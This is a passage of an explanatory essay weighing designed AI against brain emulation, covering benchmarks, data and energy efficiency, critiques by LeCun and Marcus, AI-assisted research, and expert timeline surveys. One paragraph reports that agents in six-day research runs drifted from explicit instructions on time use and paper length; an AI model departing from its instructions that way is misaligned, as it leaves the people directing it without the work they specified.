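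GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday errands, compared with 49.3% for a model from December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Users helped write the marking criteria, which makes the errands easier to grade than a research project, where part of the difficulty is knowing what a good result would be.

### How many words it takes to learn a language

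Critics also point to gaps that don't show up in test scores. The most familiar is that models need far more text than people do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

In the BabyLM Challenge, held since 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. One of its tests uses pairs of sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. In the first year, the winning entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The winning entries used an improved design and were trained on the same text many times.

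A network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But a 13-year-old can also hold a conversation, follow an argument and explain a joke, and no BabyLM entry comes close to that. In 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher under the same word limit, so computing power can make up for some of the missing text.

Children also learn from what they see and do. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one baby's head, along with the words spoken nearby. Given a word, the network could then pick the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a modest skill, but the network had seen only a small part of one child's experience.

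A system that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child can still reach human level, as long as that many words exist. The inefficiency matters more in areas with little data, such as a new field of science or the unwritten habits of one company. Success in those areas is also hard to check automatically, which may be part of why agents do badly there.

### What evolution supplies

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that comparisons between AI systems and children overlook how much ability is inborn. Animals do many things without learning them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. In his view, many abilities that people attribute to learning were produced by evolution and are inherited in the brain's wiring.

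The genome is too small to list that wiring connection by connection. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where 100 trillion synapses lead would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. So the genome has to contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it pushes evolution towards rules that work in many situations.

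On this view, training a network from random parameters takes so much text because it corresponds to evolution and childhood together. This explanation doesn't show that the inefficiency is a barrier. The genome is even encouraging for engineers, since it holds the inherited part of a brain's design in less than a gigabyte. Finding the right information could still be very hard, though, and a genome works only inside a cell that can read it.

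In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks. They compressed the connections of trained networks by several orders of magnitude into a small "genome" that could generate them again. Before any further training, some of the regenerated networks performed nearly as well as the originals. Builders could therefore supply innate wiring if they knew what it should be, and they might find it by training.

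### Learning after training

People keep learning on the job, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use. Further training can damage abilities it already has. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Developers now limit such damage by mixing old training material with the new, but this makes continuous learning slow and expensive.

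Models can also learn from the text in their context without changing their parameters. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability directly by not telling the player the rules, and GPT-6 Astra's scores show that models can learn a good deal this way. The model loses what it has learned when the context is cleared, unless the surrounding software keeps notes. Managing the context better raised Astra's score so much that such software may substitute for a good deal of lasting learning. This approach has worked less well over longer periods. In Kirgis and colleagues' six-day runs, the agents drifted away from explicit instructions about how to spend their time and how long the paper could be.

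In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake these models, just as learning and search overtook hand-written knowledge.

### Energy and physical skill

Brooks complained in 2019 that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. The difference in training is much larger. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 310 million kilowatt-hours to train its 2025 model Grok 4, roughly what 90,000 brains use in that time.

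A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every person has to grow up separately. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, the energy a brain uses in 43 seconds. An agent that works for hours needs far more. Energy use makes AI expensive and seriously constrains robots that carry their own batteries, but it doesn't stop a machine in a data centre from being human-level.

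Physical skill is only partly a cognitive ability, but it is where machines seem least like humans. Brooks (2025) argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because videos of people using their hands don't record what the hands feel. The skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the relevant kinds.

Robots have nonetheless started to do useful work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That task is far more predictable than cooking in a stranger's kitchen. The result also doesn't address Brooks's point about touch, because sorting parts may not need much of it.

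### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). After leaving Meta, he founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

One of LeCun's arguments is mathematical. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, and can't recover, the probability that an answer of n words is right is

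(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 1% chance of being a mistake (e = 1%), an answer of 100 words is right 37% of the time and one of 1,000 words only 0.004% of the time. The formula is correct if models can't recover from mistakes, but recent models often notice a mistake in their reasoning, go back and try something else. If the formula described these models, they would almost never finish tasks that take people hours, because the models write many thousands of words along the way.

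LeCun's other argument compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text a large language model trains on. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. However, what the eyes see changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes add little information. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn to talk and reason, though they do have touch, hearing and movement. The comparison is stronger evidence that a machine needs more than text to control a robot than that it needs more than text to do mathematics or write programs.

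The psychologist Gary Marcus expects networks that learn from examples to fail unpredictably in situations unlike those examples. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence.

The results in mathematics and programming since 2022 are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. ARC-AGI-3 also consists of unfamiliar games, the kind of case in which he would expect failure. He can reply that today's systems already combine neural networks with symbols, because they write and run programs, and in 2025 he said this vindicated him. He has a point, although the systems mostly write those programs themselves, whereas people wrote the rules for older AI.

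Marcus's complaint about unpredictable failure has held up better. A model that finishes 79% of one kind of research task and 25% of another performs very unevenly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 model, can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He says most of the feedback he saw was negative.

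LeCun and Marcus both deny that more computing power and text will be enough for the present kind of system to reach human level. LeCun wants a different training goal and Marcus a different architecture, but either would still be a designed mind, and neither critic says that people can't build a human-level machine.

### Where the ideas came from

None of the results above required a theory of the brain, which is strong evidence against the view that nobody can build high-level abilities without first learning how they work in people. The results did require ideas, including the transformer and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More money lets researchers try more ideas, but a funder can't buy a good one at a known price the way it can buy a microscope or a data centre.

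Until recently, the ideas behind AI systems came from people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Two months later the company asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its models had come from. Infobae reports that those who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named.

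AI may already be speeding up AI development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

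Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

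If AI systems become a reliable source of good ideas, more computing power will produce more ideas as well as allow larger training runs, and Brooks's objection will be much weaker. Hardware could still hold up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if new algorithms help mainly at large scale, even a sudden, large improvement in them would bring limited gains until someone built the computers to use them.

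## What experts expect

Researchers can't tell from the brain models and AI systems of 2026 when either route might reach human level, so they have also surveyed specialists. They have mostly asked neuroscientists about copying brains and AI researchers about designing minds, which makes the answers hard to compare.

### Whether a preserved brain holds enough information

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 had work listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference.

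The first question was whether advanced enough techniques could extract at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. A majority, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. But most also thought that reading a memory would require the types and positions of at least some individual molecules, which an ordinary connectome doesn't record.

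They then considered an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemicals and cold. They estimated the probability that its structure, together with recordings from *other* members of the species, would in theory be enough for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal itself before it died. The gap suggests many neuroscientists doubt that structure can replace recordings, which is the structure-to-function problem.

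On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, the median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also tended to expect their colleagues to answer much as they had, so many probably don't realise how divided the field is.

The survey also asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one member of three species:

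| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are medians, and the dates for humans are coarse because respondents picked from a list with no options between 2095 and 2125 or between 2125 and 2150.

### Why people who work on emulation expect it sooner

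Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. Even his latest date, around 2100, is earlier than the neuroscientists' median.

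Their forecasts differ partly because they were predicting different things. In the neuroscientists' survey, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it was based on. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from many people's data and without any one person's memories or personality.

Schons is optimistic mainly because wiring diagrams are getting cheaper. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons says he found the idea of emulating a brain absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

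None of these advances records what neurons do, so his later dates depend on inferring activity from structure, which he calls speculative. Even his date for small animals requires more complete recordings than any made so far. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, no experiment has captured single spikes from more than 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the work much. Laboratories have to preserve, stain and image real tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do it.

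### Whether AI researchers think present methods are enough

The best-known survey result on designed minds comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It asked AI researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with human-like breadth. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 participants, 67% from academia and 53% from North America. The question covered all current AI approaches, although the headline mentions only language models.

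TechSpot attributes the 76% to all 475 participants, but far fewer may have answered that question. According to the full report, AAAI (2025), participants chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. The survey is also old by the field's standards, since the panel behind it finished work in spring 2025, before GPT-5 and all 2026 results. The "current approaches" of that time put less computing power into reinforcement learning than today's do.

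The respondents doubted the fourth claim, that the remaining work is a matter of scale and skill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the vast spending on scaling because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems. But the respondents were not saying that human-level AI is impossible. According to the report's chapter on AI with bodies, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance.

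A smaller poll from October 2026 shows that researchers can think AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. 22.3% said AGI already exists, 43.7% expected it within five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% said that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI already exists or will within five years, at least 18% must have held both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

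### Dates for a designed mind

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

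The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. At least 264 experts and superforecasters answered its survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI:

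- it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

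People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes the event will happen at all. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, gives only a 40% chance by 2050. Linear interpolation between the published dates puts the overall probability at 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from two questions.

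The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its model uses METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update whose title puts the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. This would probably lead to human-level AI soon afterwards, but it is a different milestone from those in the surveys.

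### How the wording moves the dates

The AI Impacts survey also asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The 50% date for this was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. That makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers can't fully explain the gap. The occupation date is also unstable. It was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

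AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways to ask experts for a date: name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. Respondents with a settled view would give matching answers to both. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single median year. For an earlier survey, it suggests saying that experts put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

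The Forecasting Research Institute's wording also complicates the forecasts, because panellists predict what other panellists will agree on. Someone might expect a machine to meet the definition by 2040 but doubt that half the panel would agree that it had. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had framed a question of this kind.

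| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | An emulation that behaves just like one person's brain | 2125 |
| Schons | A convincing generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

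The last three dates average 2063, but that average doesn't forecast any particular event, because the dates are for different milestones, only one is conditional, and the respondents answered up to 17 months apart in a period when AI changed a great deal.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, but we can see whether such forecasts have changed over time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a median estimate of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The recent shift looks like a reasonable reaction to better AI systems, but a date that moved 17 years between 2022 and 2024 could easily move again.

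Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest task, as measured by METR, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam puts it at four hours). More than 80% of the increase expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. METR had tested the model in March, so part of the surprise came from the delay in publishing the result.

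A single result is limited evidence, but it suggests that the panel's median expert underestimates how fast AI improves on benchmarks, so the 2050 forecast may be too late. It is unclear by how much, because the panel's definition concerns paid work, and AI agents have improved more slowly at paid work than on benchmarks.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 2009, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. He was leading a project and seeking support for it, which is a reason for some caution about Schons's dates too. By contrast, Cotra's forecast moved earlier over two years, from about 2050 to about 2040.

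### Which route they expect first

Almost any reading of these forecasts puts designed minds before emulated ones. Even the 2098 date for automating every occupation is earlier than the neuroscientists' 2125 date for a human emulation, and the other survey dates are at least 75 years earlier than 2125. Only Schons's most optimistic date is close to the AI panel's median.

The comparison favours emulation because the AI surveys set a higher bar. A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would be human-level but would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test, since an ordinary person doesn't outperform top professionals in every office job. AI Impacts sets the bar at machines that are better and cheaper than people at everything. If respondents had been asked only about AI that matches people at cognitive tasks, their dates would probably have been even earlier.

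None of these surveys asked whether human-level AI *requires* emulating a brain, but there is little sign that respondents think it does. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on AI with bodies, 80% agreed that it helps to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, but borrowing ideas from these fields is much less than copying a brain. Schons argues for emulation mainly as a scientific tool, for example to run experiments on a computer before trying them on animals. He became interested in it as a way to make advanced AI safer, but says he is now less sure about that because AI is developing so fast.

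### How much the experts know

Response rates to these surveys were low, at 10% for AI Impacts, 7.3% for the COSYNE neuroscientists and 12.1% for the memory specialists. This could bias the results, because people who find brain emulation exciting may be more willing to spend 20 minutes on questions about it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reduced this risk by saying in the invitation only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, and by paying respondents $20 or $75. They have a stake in the subject, since one works for a foundation devoted to preserving people and another has written a book about abolishing death.

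The AI Impacts sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. Those researchers see new systems first, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in rapid progress.

Surprisingly, neuroscientists who knew more about memory, brain preservation or neural modelling did not give significantly different probabilities of decoding memories from a preserved brain. Specialists would normally agree with one another more than with outsiders if the answer were well understood. The lack of agreement on which features of a brain store its memories is therefore better evidence than any of the dates, and it counts against the claim that science already has the principles needed to copy a brain.

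Comparing the two routes also takes knowledge of both neuroscience and machine learning, and few people have trained in both. An AI researcher may not know how hard it is to record from a mouse's brain, and a neuroscientist may not have followed the past year of AI research. The COSYNE respondents probably come closest to knowing both fields, but the survey covered only brains.
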